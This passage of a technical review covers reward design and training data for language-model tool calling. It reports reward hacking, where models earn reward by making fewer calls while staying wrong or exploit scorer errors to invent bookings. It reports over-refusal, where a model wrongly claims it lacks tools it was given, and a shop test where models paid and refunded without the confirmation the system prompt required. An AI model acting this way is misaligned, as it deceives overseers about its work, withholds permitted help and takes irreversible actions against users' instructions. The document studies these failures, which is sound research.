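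A likely explanation is that the rewards discourage calls to unsuitable tools but do little to teach a model to ask for a missing value. The *ASTRA* environments also had no user to answer such a question, and Tian and colleagues list conversations with users as future work. *Synthesize and Reward* included requests with missing information in its training data, but its reward gives little weight to whether the values are right.

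### Learned reward models

If the reward depends on what the user said, and not only on reference calls, it needs a grader that takes the conversation as input. The grader can be a learned reward model, as in RLHF, or a language model prompted to grade each rollout against a list of criteria.

The Agents-A1 Team at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (2026), in *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters*, combine grading of this sort with an ordinary success reward. Each attempt at a tool task earns 1 if it fully succeeds and 0 if it does not. It also gets a process score, the share of criteria that it satisfied. The advantage of rollout $i$ is

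$$A_i = A_i^{\text{out}} + 0.5\,A_i^{\text{proc}},$$

where the second term applies only to failed attempts and compares them only with one another. Successful attempts already satisfy every criterion, so the team saw no reason to reward them twice. The process score helps most when every attempt in a group fails. The success rewards are then all equal, but the criteria can still rank the failures. If one criterion were that every value must come from the user or a tool, an attempt that stopped to ask for the date could rank above one that made it up. The team trained on just 64 tasks in this way, chosen because the model often came close to solving them, and reused each task many times.

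*One Policy Is Enough* offers some indirect evidence about learned scorers. CheMatAgent, the system it compares against, uses two learned scorers, one for individual steps and one for final answers, to guide a search through possible sequences of calls. Its developers trained the answer scorer partly on scores from a GPT model. The paper's simpler F1-trained models chose tools more accurately than CheMatAgent, with an F1 of 95.76 versus 90.80 on Qwen-2.5-7B and 95.93 versus 92.47 on Llama-3.1-8B.

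But on Llama, the best CheMatAgent version answered 72.3% of questions correctly, compared with 64.0%, and its arguments were also more precise. The learned scorers may explain part of the improvement, since they evaluate the answer, unlike the F1 reward. The search probably helped too, and this comparison cannot separate the two effects. A GPT model also judged the final answers, and it could favor a system trained on GPT scores.

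End results like these do not measure how often a scorer judges calls correctly. Measuring that requires comparing its judgments with human ones, as Xu and colleagues did for GPT-4o. Even close agreement is weak evidence of how well the scorer will work as a reward, because the kind of error matters more than the number.

Suppose a correct call earns a reward of 1, deferring earns 0, an invented call earns −1, and the scorer mistakes a random 10% of invented calls for correct ones. The average reward for an invented call then rises from −1 to −0.8, which slightly lowers the confidence above which calling earns more than deferring, from 50% to 44%. If the errors instead all fall on bookings with a plausible date in the near future, the model earns full reward for every such date it makes up. Reinforcement learning will make those bookings more common, and the scorer's error rate on the model's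 new responses will then be much higher than the 10% the developer measured before training.

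## Penalties for unnecessary calls

A precision term counts every call that isn't in the reference as unnecessary. But the reference records how one solver did the task, and another model may need more or fewer calls. If a user asks how long the flight from Vienna to Lisbon takes, a large model may already know the answer, while a small one needs to call `search_flights`.

*OTC* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) defines the optimal number of calls as the smallest number with which a given model reaches the correct answer to a given question. *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead applies the same standard to every model. It counts a call as necessary only if "a competent model" could not answer correctly without the tool, which excludes calls made for convenience, such as simple arithmetic or double-checking. Under this standard, a small model can lose reward for looking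 up a flight time that a larger model would have known, even if the small model could only guess without the lookup.

A tool call can also fail to help when a model cannot complete a task alone. Wu and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, therefore distinguish whether a call is needed from whether it would help. They found that models often misjudge both. For most of the open models they tested, small predictors based on the model's internal activity made better decisions about when to call a tool than the model did.

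These definitions suit tools that return information. A model cannot book a flight by reasoning alone, so a call to `book_flight` is necessary whenever the user wants a booking.

### How a price per call changes the best policy

The simplest penalty subtracts a fixed amount $\alpha$ from the reward for every call. If the model is right with probability $q_0$ from memory and $q_1$ after one call, the call raises the expected reward only when $q_1 - q_0 > \alpha$.

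Suppose the user asks about the flight's duration and departure terminal. The model gets the duration right 60% of the time from memory and 95% after a search. It gets the terminal right 5% of the time from memory and only 30% after a search, because few listings include it. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The table shows the expected reward for answering from memory and for searching once.

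| Penalty | Duration: memory / search | Terminal: memory / search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 / 0.95 | 0.05 / 0.30 |
| 0.3 per call | 0.60 / 0.65 | 0.05 / 0.00 |
| 0.5 per call | 0.60 / 0.45 | 0.05 / −0.20 |
| OTC's scaling | 0.60 / 0.82 | 0.05 / 0.26 |

With a search penalty of 0.3, the model does best by searching for the duration, which it often knows, and guessing the terminal, which it almost never knows. At 0.5, it does best by never searching. A fixed penalty discourages calls on hard questions because it applies even when the answer is wrong.

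OTC avoids this by multiplying instead of subtracting. A wrong answer earns 0 however many calls the model made, and a correct answer earns a fraction that shrinks with the number of calls $m$. In the version for PPO, the fraction is

$$\cos\left(\frac{m\pi}{2m+c}\right),$$

where $c$ is the maximum number of calls. With $c=4$, a correct answer earns 1 without calls, 0.87 after one call, 0.71 after two and 0.50 after four. The model should then search whenever $q_0/q_1$ is below 0.87, which is true of both questions in the table.

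The GRPO version compares each rollout with $n$, the fewest calls in any correct rollout for that question so far. If $n$ is at least 1, the fraction simplifies to $\sin\big(m\pi/(m+n)\big)$. With $n=2$, a correct answer earns 1 after two calls, 0.95 after three and 0.87 after four. If the model has ever answered the question correctly without a call, even by luck, $n$ is 0 and the cosine formula applies.

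Wang and colleagues also tried adding the two rewards, and found that the model increased its total reward by making fewer calls without getting the answer right. GRPO's advantage formula helps explain this. A group might contain eight rollouts that all give a wrong answer, four after one search and four without searching. With a fixed penalty per call, the advantage is 1 for each rollout that did not search and −1 for each that did, whether the penalty is 0.01 or 0.5. The model therefore learns to search less, even though its answers are wrong either way. With OTC's scaling, all eight rollouts receive a reward of 0, so the model learns nothing from the group.

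The same cancellation happens under both schemes when all eight answers are correct. A developer therefore can't protect useful calls just by making the penalty small, because training on easy questions still discourages calls just as strongly. If the habit of not calling spreads to harder questions, the model will skip calls it needs.

Wang and colleagues used OTC to train Qwen2.5-7B on factual questions with a search tool, and compared it with Search-R1, a method that rewards only the final answer. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several articles, the GRPO version of OTC averaged 1.0 searches per question, compared with 3.7 for Search-R1, and its accuracy was 36.6%, compared with 38.0%. Some of the reduction in searches may come from the prompt, because they also changed it to tell the model to call the tool only when necessary.

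In a preliminary test on AIME 2024 competition problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model cut its calls to a code interpreter from 2.0 to 0.6 per problem. It solved six of the 30 problems (20.0%), down from eight (26.7%). The paper's measure of "tool productivity", the number of correct answers per 100 calls, still rose from 13.4 to 33.3. This measure is a misleading summary because it can rise while the model gets worse at the task.

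### Comparing success with and without the tool

Having a model attempt each question with and without tools is a more direct way to find out whether it needs them. Mao, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this in *ToolVision* for an 8-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. Its tools read text, find and count objects, estimate depth and edit images.

After SFT, the model first attempted each question 16 times without tools. If it was right at most eight times, it made eight more attempts in which it could choose whether to use tools. Mao and colleagues then assigned each question a weight $w$:

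- 0.5 if at least two attempts succeeded with a tool and at most one succeeded without (8,460 questions)
- 0.2 if exactly one attempt succeeded with a tool (6,481 questions)
- 0 if the model had been right in 9 to 15 of the original 16 attempts (9,980 questions).

They dropped questions that the model always answered correctly without tools, and hard ones on which tools brought no clear benefit. The reward for a rollout with $n$ calls is

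$$R = R_{\text{acc}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{format}} + w\,R_{\text{tool}} - 0.05\max(0, n-6).$$

$R_{\text{acc}}$ rewards a correct answer and $R_{\text{format}}$ rewards correct formatting. $R_{\text{tool}}$ is 1 if the answer is correct, the model used at least one tool, and no call caused an error. Otherwise it is 0. A needless call brings no penalty until the seventh. The scheme works mainly by giving a bonus for calls on questions where tools seemed to help.

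Mao and colleagues compared this question-dependent bonus with a uniform bonus of 0.2 on every question. The average weight in their data is about 0.22, so the two schemes offer a similar total bonus and differ mostly in how they distribute it across questions. The uniform bonus did worse on all nine benchmarks, by up to 18.1 percentage points, and led to more pointless operations, such as redisplaying an unchanged image. This is good evidence that the bonus has to depend on the question.

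The labels are still only a rough measure of necessity. A question that the model answers correctly in 8 of 16 attempts without tools, but in only 2 of 8 with them, can receive the highest weight. Accuracy halved in this case, so the tools may have made the answers worse. Mao and colleagues argue that a model that can answer without tools would do so, since no reward favors tools at this stage. But SFT had just trained this model to use tools, so it may have called them even when it didn't need them. Comparing success rates between the two sets of attempts would be a better test. The labels also stay fixed during reinforcement learning, even though the model may stop needing some of the calls.

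### An irrelevant cue that triggers searches

Yang and colleagues studied a different source of unnecessary calls by testing whether a model would learn to call a tool because of an irrelevant feature of the prompt. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 500 factual questions from Natural Questions, where web search helps, and 500 math problems from DeepMath, where a Python interpreter helps. The reward depended only on the final answer.

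In each run, all the questions of one kind received the same cue. Factual questions received a fake web-index label, a tag with the word "REFERENCE", or an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. Mathematics problems received the header of a Python notebook cell, the opening line of a Python script, or a tag with the word "CODE". None of these cues carries information about which tool the question needs.

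They then tested each model on the same questions with and without the cue. For models trained with the cue on factual questions, the table gives the rate of search calls on mathematics problems, where searching is unnecessary. GSM8K is a set of grade-school mathematics problems that the model had not seen in training.

| Cue | DeepMath: with / without cue (%) | GSM8K: with / without cue (%) |
|---|---|---|
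| Web-index label | 22.6 / 2.7 | 40.1 / 0.9 |
| Answer-tag instruction | 23.4 / 1.7 | 9.5 / 0.0 |
| Reference tag | 9.5 / 1.8 | 21.3 / 1.2 |

The web-index label raised the search rate on GSM8K by 39.2 percentage points. In models trained without any cue, adding a cue at test time changed the rate by less than two points, so the model learned in training to associate the label with searching.

Cues for the Python tool had little effect, changing the rate of Python calls on factual questions by between −0.3 and 5.2 points, about the same as in models trained without the cues. Yang and colleagues suspected this was because the model had learned to answer factual questions but not to solve the mathematics problems. During training, its accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but stayed between 45% and 50% on mathematics.

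Another explanation is that the Python cues were weaker. To distinguish the two explanations, Yang and colleagues swapped the cues, attaching the Python cues to factual questions and the search cues to mathematics questions. The table shows how much each kind of cue, after the swap, increased calls to the tool it was associated with in training.

| Questions with the cue in training | Cue fits the tool | Cue does not fit the tool |
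|---|---|---|
| Factual (accuracy rose) | 7.7 to 39.2 points | 0.0 to 3.5 points |
| Mathematics (accuracy flat) | −0.3 to 5.2 points | −1.2 to 2.2 points |

The top row shows that the meaning of the cue matters, because only a cue that suggested searching had a large effect when the learned skill was the same. The evidence that competence matters is weaker, because it compares one tool the model learned to use well with one it did not, and search and Python differ in many other ways. A better test would train the model until it also improved at mathematics, then check whether the Python cues began to work.

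The association also has to be strong in the training data. When 80% of the examples with the answer-tag instruction were factual questions, the instruction raised searches on DeepMath by 11.7 points, but at 70% it had no effect. Breaking the pattern in some training examples may therefore be enough to prevent the extra searches, though each condition was a single run of 30 training steps.

### A language model as judge

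Yang and colleagues' own remedy was to have GPT-5 Nano judge whether the question requires each tool call, given the question, the tool's name and its input. A correct answer earns 1, and each call judged unnecessary subtracts 0.5. The table compares models trained with the cue before and after this change, on problems that include the cue.

| Cue | Searches on GSM8K (%) | GSM8K accuracy (%) | DeepMath accuracy (%) |
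|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | 40.1 → 0.2 | 83.0 → 92.8 | 53.4 → 55.2 |
| Answer-tag instruction | 9.5 → 0.3 | 81.6 → 91.8 | 48.8 → 55.2 |
| Reference tag | 21.3 → 0.1 | 86.4 → 92.0 | 56.4 → 58.6 |

The searches almost disappeared and accuracy rose, but fewer searches explain only part of the improvement. For the web-index label, accuracy on GSM8K also rose from 84.4% to 88.8% on problems without the cue, where the model had hardly searched before. The reward did not always fully match training without a cue. On DeepMath problems with the label, the model trained without a cue scored 59.0%, while the model trained with the reward scored 55.2%.

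The main limitation is that Yang and colleagues report this reward's effects only on mathematics. A model that had stopped searching would look perfect there, even if it could no longer answer factual questions that require a search. The judge may add to this problem, because it can label a search unnecessary when a competent model could recall the fact but the 7-billion-parameter model can't. If it wrongly penalizes 40% of necessary searches, the average penalty for a necessary search is 0.2, and searching is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 20 percentage points.

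The cue might also mislead the judge. Yang and colleagues give it the "original question" without stating whether they remove the cue first. If a web-index label remains next to a mathematics problem, the judge could wrongly classify the problem as requiring a search. The judge's success in these tests suggests that this rarely happened, but the tests used artificial cues that appeared on every question of one kind. Real prompts contain many weaker patterns at once, and these subtler cues could mislead the judge more often.

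Counting double-checks as unnecessary would be risky for the travel assistant. A model that confirms the fare just before charging the user's card would lose half the reward for a correct booking.

### When the penalty removes calls the model needs

A penalty on lookups can also encourage invented values. Suppose the travel date is in the user's calendar, and looking it up guarantees a correct booking. The threshold for guessing is then the same as when the model could ask the user, with the lookup penalty replacing the penalty for interrupting. If a correct booking earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns -1, and the lookup penalty is 0.1, the model should guess only if it is more than 95% sure of the date. With a lookup penalty of 0.5, the threshold falls to 75%, so a model that is 80% sure of the date from the user's earlier trips should book without checking the calendar.

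Several experiments have measured the effects of penalties that make models call tools less often. In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) reimplemented OTC and used it to train Qwen3.5 models of three sizes. The table shows results for their 4-billion-parameter model alongside two of Wang and colleagues' own results. GAIA consists of long tasks for assistants, while 2Wiki and Bamboogle contain factual questions that require several steps. Ye and colleagues compare their model with an untrained one, while Wang and colleagues compare theirs with models trained by reinforcement learning without a penalty.

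| Experiment | Test | Correct (%) | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | GAIA | 27.5 → 28.1 | 8.27 → 4.14 |
| Ye and colleagues | 2Wiki | 66.0 → 52.0 | 3.09 → 1.51 |
| Ye and colleagues | HotpotQA | 45.2 → 30.6 | 2.89 → 0.77 |
| Wang and colleagues, 7B | HotpotQA | 38.0 → 36.6 | 3.74 → 1.01 |
| Wang and colleagues, 7B | Bamboogle | 37.5 → 25.0 | 3.64 → 0.78 |

On GAIA, the model made half as many calls without losing accuracy, because many of its earlier calls had been useless. A judge reviewed 221 attempts at GAIA tasks by the two larger untrained models and found that 68% of all calls could be removed without breaking the chain of evidence for the answer. Most questions in 2Wiki and HotpotQA need two facts, and the model made few unnecessary calls on them. Wang and colleagues' model lost little accuracy on HotpotQA, which was part of its training data, but lost a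 third of its accuracy on Bamboogle, which was not. Bamboogle has only 125 questions, so the size of that loss is uncertain.

After step 300, the penalty reduced the 27-billion-parameter model's calls to 0.01 per rollout, so Ye and colleagues had to use an earlier checkpoint for their comparisons. A model has trouble recovering from this state because GRPO has almost no useful calls left to reinforce.

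*AdaTIR* (2026) also compared OTC with its own penalty, which accounts for question difficulty. With only one call allowed per problem, OTC reduced accuracy by up to 14.2%, while *AdaTIR*'s penalty cut calls by 44.4% on AIME 2024 and raised accuracy by 6.6 percentage points. This agrees with Ye and colleagues' results, but both groups tested their own reimplementation of a rival method.

Penalties don't always reduce accuracy. *ToolSciVer* (2026), which trains models to check scientific claims against charts and other figures, added OTC's efficiency term to its reward. Calls fell from 1.05 to 0.74 per claim, and accuracy rose by 4.2 and 5.1 percentage points on two benchmarks. The test prompt encouraged tool use, so it had probably caused some of the removed calls.

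Calls can also disappear without a penalty. When Mao and colleagues trained their image model without any reward for using tools, its calls fell to zero while its total reward kept rising. They attribute this to the model learning to avoid calls because a call can fail in ways that a direct answer can't. *OpenThinkIMG* (2025) reports that calls to image tools fell from 0.63 to about 0.1 per question during training, and interprets the drop as efficiency. The number of calls alone doesn't show which explanation is right. To find out, a developer would need to make the trained model use the tool on questions it now answers directly, and check whether its accuracy improves.

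### Prices that depend on the task

Ye and colleagues' own method, CARE-PO, sets a budget for each training task in advance. A language model reduces a successful solution to its essential steps and lists the evidence each step provides. The number of steps becomes the budget $B$, and training does not change it, whereas OTC's standard tightens as the model finds shorter solutions. The cost of a rollout is

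$$u = \frac{S}{B} + (1-\text{Cov}),$$

where $S$ is the number of calls, with repeated calls counted twice, and $\text{Cov}$ is the share of the listed evidence that the model found. At the middle of three price levels, a correct answer earns

$$1 + 0.5\tanh(1-u).$$

With a budget of four calls, a model that finds all the evidence in two calls and answers correctly earns 1.23, and one that makes six calls earns 0.77. A lucky guess without any calls earns 1, less than the short search, because missing all the evidence is penalized as much as using all four calls. A wrong answer earns partial credit for the evidence found, but always less than a correct one. Ye and colleagues also add the original successful solution to every group, so that at least one rollout contains useful calls.

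None of the three models stopped calling tools. With a low-effort tag in the prompt, the 4-billion-parameter model answered 44.8% of HotpotQA questions correctly, almost as many as the untrained model. It made 1.25 calls per question, half a call more than with OTC. The result depended on training. When Ye and colleagues gave the untrained 9-billion-parameter model a call budget in its prompt, it made slightly more calls on GAIA and solved fewer tasks.

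CARE-PO still removes some calls that models need. On GAIA, 21% of the calls that the low-effort setting removed from the 9-billion-parameter model were necessary, according to the paper's judge, although the model's success rate hardly changed. On 2Wiki, the same model's success rate fell from 75.8% to 63.2%. The training tasks may partly explain this, since each came from a solution with at least five calls and so had more room for cuts than shorter questions do.

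Other researchers treat efficiency and accuracy as separate objectives so that the penalty for calls doesn't compete with correctness. In *Act Wisely*, Yan and colleagues (2026) apply the efficiency objective only to rollouts with correct answers, which stops the model from gaining reward by giving a wrong answer with few calls. They report far fewer calls and higher accuracy. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) uses an efficiency reward that shrinks as a rollout's calls exceed the fewest in any successful rollout. That reward depends only on the number of calls, so a rollout with a wrong answer can still earn it in full. When every answer in a group is correct, both efficiency objectives favor the rollouts with the fewest calls, even if some of those answers were lucky guesses.

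## Training examples in which no available tool fits

A penalty on calls makes a model use tools less often, but it doesn't teach the model to recognise when none of its tools can do the job. Most training data doesn't teach this either. Developers usually build an example by starting from a tool and writing a request for it, so nearly every prompt that lists tools leads to a call.

SFT reproduces the frequencies in its data, so a model trained only on prompts where an available tool fits learns to call a tool every time. It can do this by picking the closest tool and filling in the arguments, without checking whether the tool does what the user asked. As a result, it also makes calls for requests that no available tool can serve.

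In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on about 6,000 examples from a simulated office and 15,000 public examples. Every public example contained a call. BFCL's irrelevance detection test has 240 prompts for which no available tool fits, and the model correctly declined 213 of them before training and 180 after. In the failures they sampled, the model typically called the tool closest in topic. When asked for an external rate of return, it used a tool that computes the internal rate. When asked about a lion's dominant genetic trait, it entered "Lion" as the identifier of a gene variant. The same training lowered irrelevance detection in the smaller Qwen3-1.7B from 81.2% to 35.4%.

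The office examples included requests that needed no tool. But none of these requests came with a tool that looked suitable and wasn't, so the model wasn't trained on that case.

### Three ways to take away the right tool

In a negative example, the right response is to make no tool call. Developers can make one from a solvable request, such as "Book me a flight from Vienna to Lisbon on 14 November," by changing the available tools so that none fits.

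| Change | Tools offered | Target response |
|---|---|---|
| None | `search_flights`, `book_flight`, `get_weather` | A call to `book_flight` |
| Remove the needed tool | `search_flights`, `get_weather` | "I can look up flights, but I have no tool for booking one." |
| Offer an unrelated tool | `find_recipe` | "I can't book flights. My only tool finds recipes." |
| Offer a near miss | `book_train`, which also takes an origin, a destination and a date | "I can only book trains, not flights." |

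Removing the needed tool from an example is easy, and the label that no tool fits is reliable as long as no remaining tool can do the same job. The label is slightly less clear when a remaining tool can do part of the job. For example, looking up flights is useful even if the assistant then has to say that it can't book one, but a training target that declines immediately teaches it to skip the lookup. Replacing the tools with unrelated ones is just as easy, because a program can draw them at random from other examples. Relign's swapped-tool tasks also replace the tools and leave the request unchanged.

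Near misses take more work to create, because a tool on the right topic may actually serve the request. Ross and colleagues kept the tool and changed the request. Kovalenko and Redchych instead kept the request from a public example that began with a call, and replaced all the example's tools with one to three tools on a similar topic from other examples. They found these tools by comparing the words in tools' names and descriptions, and excluded near-duplicates of the tool in the original call.

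Kovalenko and Redchych then ran the original Qwen3-4B on 6,000 of these altered requests, and it declined 3,831. They kept only those, used the model's refusals as the target responses, and put 1,500 of them into the training data. This filter removes requests that an available tool does fit, but it also removes every request where the model mistook a tool that nearly fit for one that did. The remaining examples can preserve the model's existing ability to decline, but they are unlikely to improve it much.

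### Near misses compared with absent tools

Kovalenko and Redchych trained Qwen3-4B on three versions of their data. The basic version had no negative examples of these kinds. In the second, they removed the needed tool from 10% of the office tasks, or about 3% of all examples. In the third, they replaced public examples with the 1,500 near misses, which made up about 7% of the total.

The evaluation used BFCL and a simulated online shop whose 17 tools did not appear in training. In the shop, a call is destructive if it pays, cancels an order or requests a refund. The system prompt required the model to get the user's confirmation before any irreversible action.

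| Test | Original model | Basic data | Absent tools | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL irrelevance detection (%) | 88.8 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 89.6 |
| The same, on prompts from real users (%) | 81.1 | 74.4 | 66.4 | 77.6 |
| BFCL calls (%) | 88.0 | 84.8 | 87.0 | 86.7 |
| Success in the shop (%) | 74.4 | 82.6 | 77.9 | 73.9 |
| Unconfirmed destructive calls in 547 shop tasks | 7 | 24 | 42 | 64 |

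Training on examples in which the needed tool was absent did not improve irrelevance detection on BFCL's standard prompts and lowered it on prompts from real users. Kovalenko and Redchych's explanation is that the model learned to decline when it found nothing suitable in the list, but BFCL always offers a tool with a plausible name. The examples did help in an office task where the user asks for a reply to someone who never wrote. The basic model handled 19% of these requests correctly, and the model trained with absent tools handled 58%.

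Training on near misses brought irrelevance detection back to the original model's level. The remaining difference of 0.8 points is not statistically significant, but on real users' prompts the trained model was still 3.5 points worse than the original. This is roughly to be expected, because the original model had filtered the training data. The result is still useful because developers who fine-tune models for other reasons want to keep this ability.

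In the shop, however, the model trained with near misses often bought items and requested refunds without asking for confirmation. It succeeded on 7% of purchases and 5% of refunds for delivered orders, compared with 32% and 86% for the model trained on the basic data. Kovalenko and Redchych suggest that the contrast between declining and calling made the model better at choosing between the two but less likely to ask for confirmation before calling. This seems plausible, because the model learns from near misses to decline when the tool doesn't fit, and mostly learns from the rest of the data to call the tool when it does. A travel assistant trained this way might correctly refuse to book a flight with `book_train`, but charge the user's card without asking when it has `book_flight`.

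They did not test the obvious remedy of adding examples, drawn from many domains, in which the tool fits but the model asks before using it. They trained each version only once, so small differences between the columns may be due to chance, but the increase from 24 to 64 unconfirmed calls probably is not.

### Structural alignment bias

`book_train` is a difficult near miss because every detail of the request fits its schema. Vienna can be the origin, Lisbon the destination and 14 November the date. *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this structural alignment: the details in the request match the tool's parameters one to one, and each detail is a valid value for its parameter. Structural alignment bias is a model's tendency to call a tool because the details fit, even though the tool doesn't do what the user asked.

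To measure it, they wrote 101 tool templates with a blank for the kind of thing the tool handles. One template checks whether a game is on sale. Filling the blank with "Nintendo Switch" or "PlayStation" gives two tools that both take a title and a region but can't replace each other. They then paired requests meant for one tool with the other tool, which gave 5,050 pairs in which any call is wrong. They counted a call whenever the model's most probable first token was the one that opens a tool call. Each pair contains a single request, so the test doesn't cover tools that prove unsuitable partway through a task.

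The table shows how often five models made the wrong call. For the last column, Liu and colleagues added four more parameters to each tool and four matching details to each request.

| Model | Random tool (%) | Aligned tool (%) | Aligned tool, four more details (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.16 | 40.0 | 89.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.04 | 34.3 | 83.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.04 | 41.9 | 90.4 |
| ToolACE-2.5-8B | 0.12 | 40.7 | 71.5 |
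| Watt-Tool-8B | 0.00 | 10.5 | 40.0 |

Training these models to reject random tools would therefore be nearly pointless, since they already do it almost perfectly. BFCL results also suggest this. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) compares models fine-tuned on three datasets. The models wrongly called a tool on 17, 11 and 6 of the 240 irrelevance prompts, and in every wrong call the tool's name or parameters overlapped with the request.

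Aligned tools also resemble the request in topic and wording, so the table alone doesn't prove that the parameters cause the wrong calls. Liu and colleagues tested this by changing one parameter of the unsuitable tool and leaving the request unchanged. Qwen3-8B called the original tool 53.4% of the time. The rate fell to 46.2% when they added a parameter the user hadn't mentioned, to 26.1% when they removed one, and to 23.2% when they swapped one for another.

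Adding or swapping a parameter gives the model a second reason not to call the tool, because a required value is now missing. Removing a parameter doesn't, yet it still halved the rate of wrong calls, so the fit between the request's details and the tool's parameters seems to matter in itself. Similar wording does not explain the effect. Moving details of the request out of the parameters and into the tool's description made the description more like the request, but Qwen3-4B's rate of wrong calls fell from 89.8% to 65.1%.

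They then compared several remedies on Qwen3-8B, using tool templates that they had kept out of training.

| Remedy | Aligned tool (%) | Aligned tool, four more details (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4 | 82.4 |
| An instruction to point out when no tool can be used | 19.9 | 66.2 |
| One complete example of a refusal in the prompt | 63.7 | 97.0 |
| The same kind of refusal described in a sentence | 30.5 | 80.0 |
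| Adjusted attention | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| SFT on refusals | 1.4 | 4.4 |

Showing the model a complete example, with a tool definition, a request and a correct refusal, doubled the rate of wrong calls on the basic pairs. Liu and colleagues suspect that seeing another full tool definition strengthens the bias. Developers who add such an example to a prompt should therefore check that it helps.

The adjusted-attention method changes the model's internal computation without retraining. Attention weights control how much information flows from one part of the text to another. Liu and colleagues found a small set of weights that makes a call more likely when the details match the parameters, and another set that makes a call less likely when the tool has the wrong function. They weakened the first set and strengthened the second. Across all five models and all versions of the test, this lowered the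 rate of wrong calls by an average of 45.6 percentage points, compared with 11.2 for the instruction. On ACEBench, where the model has to make correct calls, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 71% to 67% on single calls and rose from 62% to 66% on parallel ones.

SFT had the lowest rates, but refusal is the correct response to every pair in the test, and Liu and colleagues report no results for the fine-tuned model on solvable requests. Kovalenko and Redchych's near-miss experiment with Qwen3-4B is also inconclusive, because they chose near misses by topic, not by whether the request's details fit the tool's parameters.

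### When negative examples cause refusals

Before making the basic version of their data, Kovalenko and Redchych trained Qwen3-4B on public data they had not filtered. About 780 examples, less than 4% of the total, contained stock refusals such as "I don't have access to tools that...". About 16% of all examples began without a tool call, either because of such a refusal or for other reasons.

The resulting model made no call on 374 of 400 simple BFCL requests, although the original model had called a tool on all of them. In 255 of those cases, it said it did not have the tool that was in its prompt. Its accuracy on BFCL's calls fell from 88.0% to 31.4%. The problem did not show up in the simulated office, where the model still completed 99.4% of tasks. Its irrelevance detection rose to 95.8%, because a model that refuses nearly every request also refuses those that no tool fits.

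Removing 1,751 public examples with stock refusals and limiting how many examples could open without a call raised accuracy on calls to 84.8%. But this filtering also removed examples of sensible refusals, which explains the drop in irrelevance detection to 75.0%. Training the model directly to make stock refusals less probable on prompts where a call was correct lowered irrelevance detection further, to 36.2%, compared with 77.5% for a model that had the same amount of additional SFT without this penalty.

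*HobbyLM* (Ganesan, Hariharan and Prabhurajhan, 2026) reports an even sharper trade-off in a 500-million-parameter model that Ganesan trained from scratch. Ganesan first trained the model to use tools on examples of single calls, then mixed in multi-turn conversations in which the assistant calls a tool, reads the result and summarises it in prose. The table shows BFCL scores on 150 examples per category.

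| Training data | Irrelevance detection (%) | Simple calls (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single calls | 15.3 | 22.7 |
| With 21% multi-turn conversations | 90.7 | 0.7 |
| Multi-turn conversations only | 95.3 | 0.0 |

A score of 0.7% is one correct call in 150. The model had not learned to tell suitable tools from unsuitable ones. According to Ganesan and colleagues, it learned from the prose summaries that an assistant's turn is usually text. The rise from 15.3% to 90.7% would look like a large improvement in reliability if it were reported alone.

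Ganesan responded by forcing a call whenever the prompt includes tools. The software writes the opening bracket of a call for the model, then changes the predicted tool name to the closest valid one. This makes the small model usable for requests that a tool can serve, but the model can no longer decline to call a tool. If it invents `book_flight` when only `book_train` exists, the software may change the name to `book_train` and produce a valid call that books a train.

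Constrained decoding did not stop the model from choosing the wrong tool either. In an earlier test on 400 held-out examples, it reduced Ganesan and colleagues' measure of invented parameters from 3.8% to 0.0%, but the share of calls that matched the reference exactly stayed at 38.5%. The grammar allowed the remaining errors, which were valid calls to the wrong tool and values in a different format from the reference, such as "us" for "US".

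### How many negative examples to use

Stock refusals contributed to the collapse of Qwen3-4B's tool calling even though they made up less than 4% of the training data, while near misses made up 7% and did no measurable harm to calls on BFCL. The overall share of such examples therefore matters less than their share among prompts that the model can't tell apart.

Suppose a training set has 1,000 examples, and in 70 of them no available tool fits, so the correct response is a refusal. If 50 of those 70 ask for a calculation, and only 30 solvable requests do, then 62.5% of the requests for a calculation end in a refusal. A model that distinguishes kinds of request, but not whether a tool fits, learns to refuse calculations at that rate, or every time if it always picks the more probable response. If the model compares the request with the tool's function, the same 70 examples need not make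 it refuse solvable requests. Kovalenko and Redchych similarly describe their unfiltered model as having extended the refusals to any request that looked like a computation.

Ross and colleagues got their best overall results from SFT with one example in which the model asks or declines for every two in which it makes a call. Compared with ordinary SFT, this mixture raised the 8-billion-parameter model's irrelevance detection on BFCL by 24.7 points, but it lowered accuracy on calls by 4.7 points for that model and by 6.2 points for the 4-billion-parameter model.

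The most systematic search for the right share of negative examples comes from question answering in banking, where a model should decline if the retrieved documents don't contain the answer. *FinRAG-12B* (2026) varied the share from 10% to 30% in two-point steps. The best balance was at 22%. With smaller shares, the model tended to give plausible answers that the documents didn't support, and above 26% it refused many questions it could have answered. These thresholds probably don't apply to tool calls, but the method does if the developer measures performance on solvable and unsolvable requests separately at each step.

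The right share of negative examples also depends on the model. Kovalenko and Redchych trained Falcon3-3B with the same absent-tool recipe. On the unfamiliar shop tools, it made 0.01 calls per task, down from 6.2 with the basic data, and its success rate fell from 35.4% to 17.4%. Phi-4-mini's success rate fell even on the office tasks it had trained for, from 68.9% to 39.6%. Qwen3-4B, trained with the same share of negative examples, still completed 99.6% of the office tasks.

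## How training for reasoning can increase invented calls

Many developers now train models to reason in writing before they answer or act, because this helps with mathematics, programming and tasks that need several tool calls. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues report that such training also makes models invent calls more often. The largest increase they found came from training data in which every prompt offered the tools that the task needed, so declining was never the right response.

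### A test in which every call is wrong

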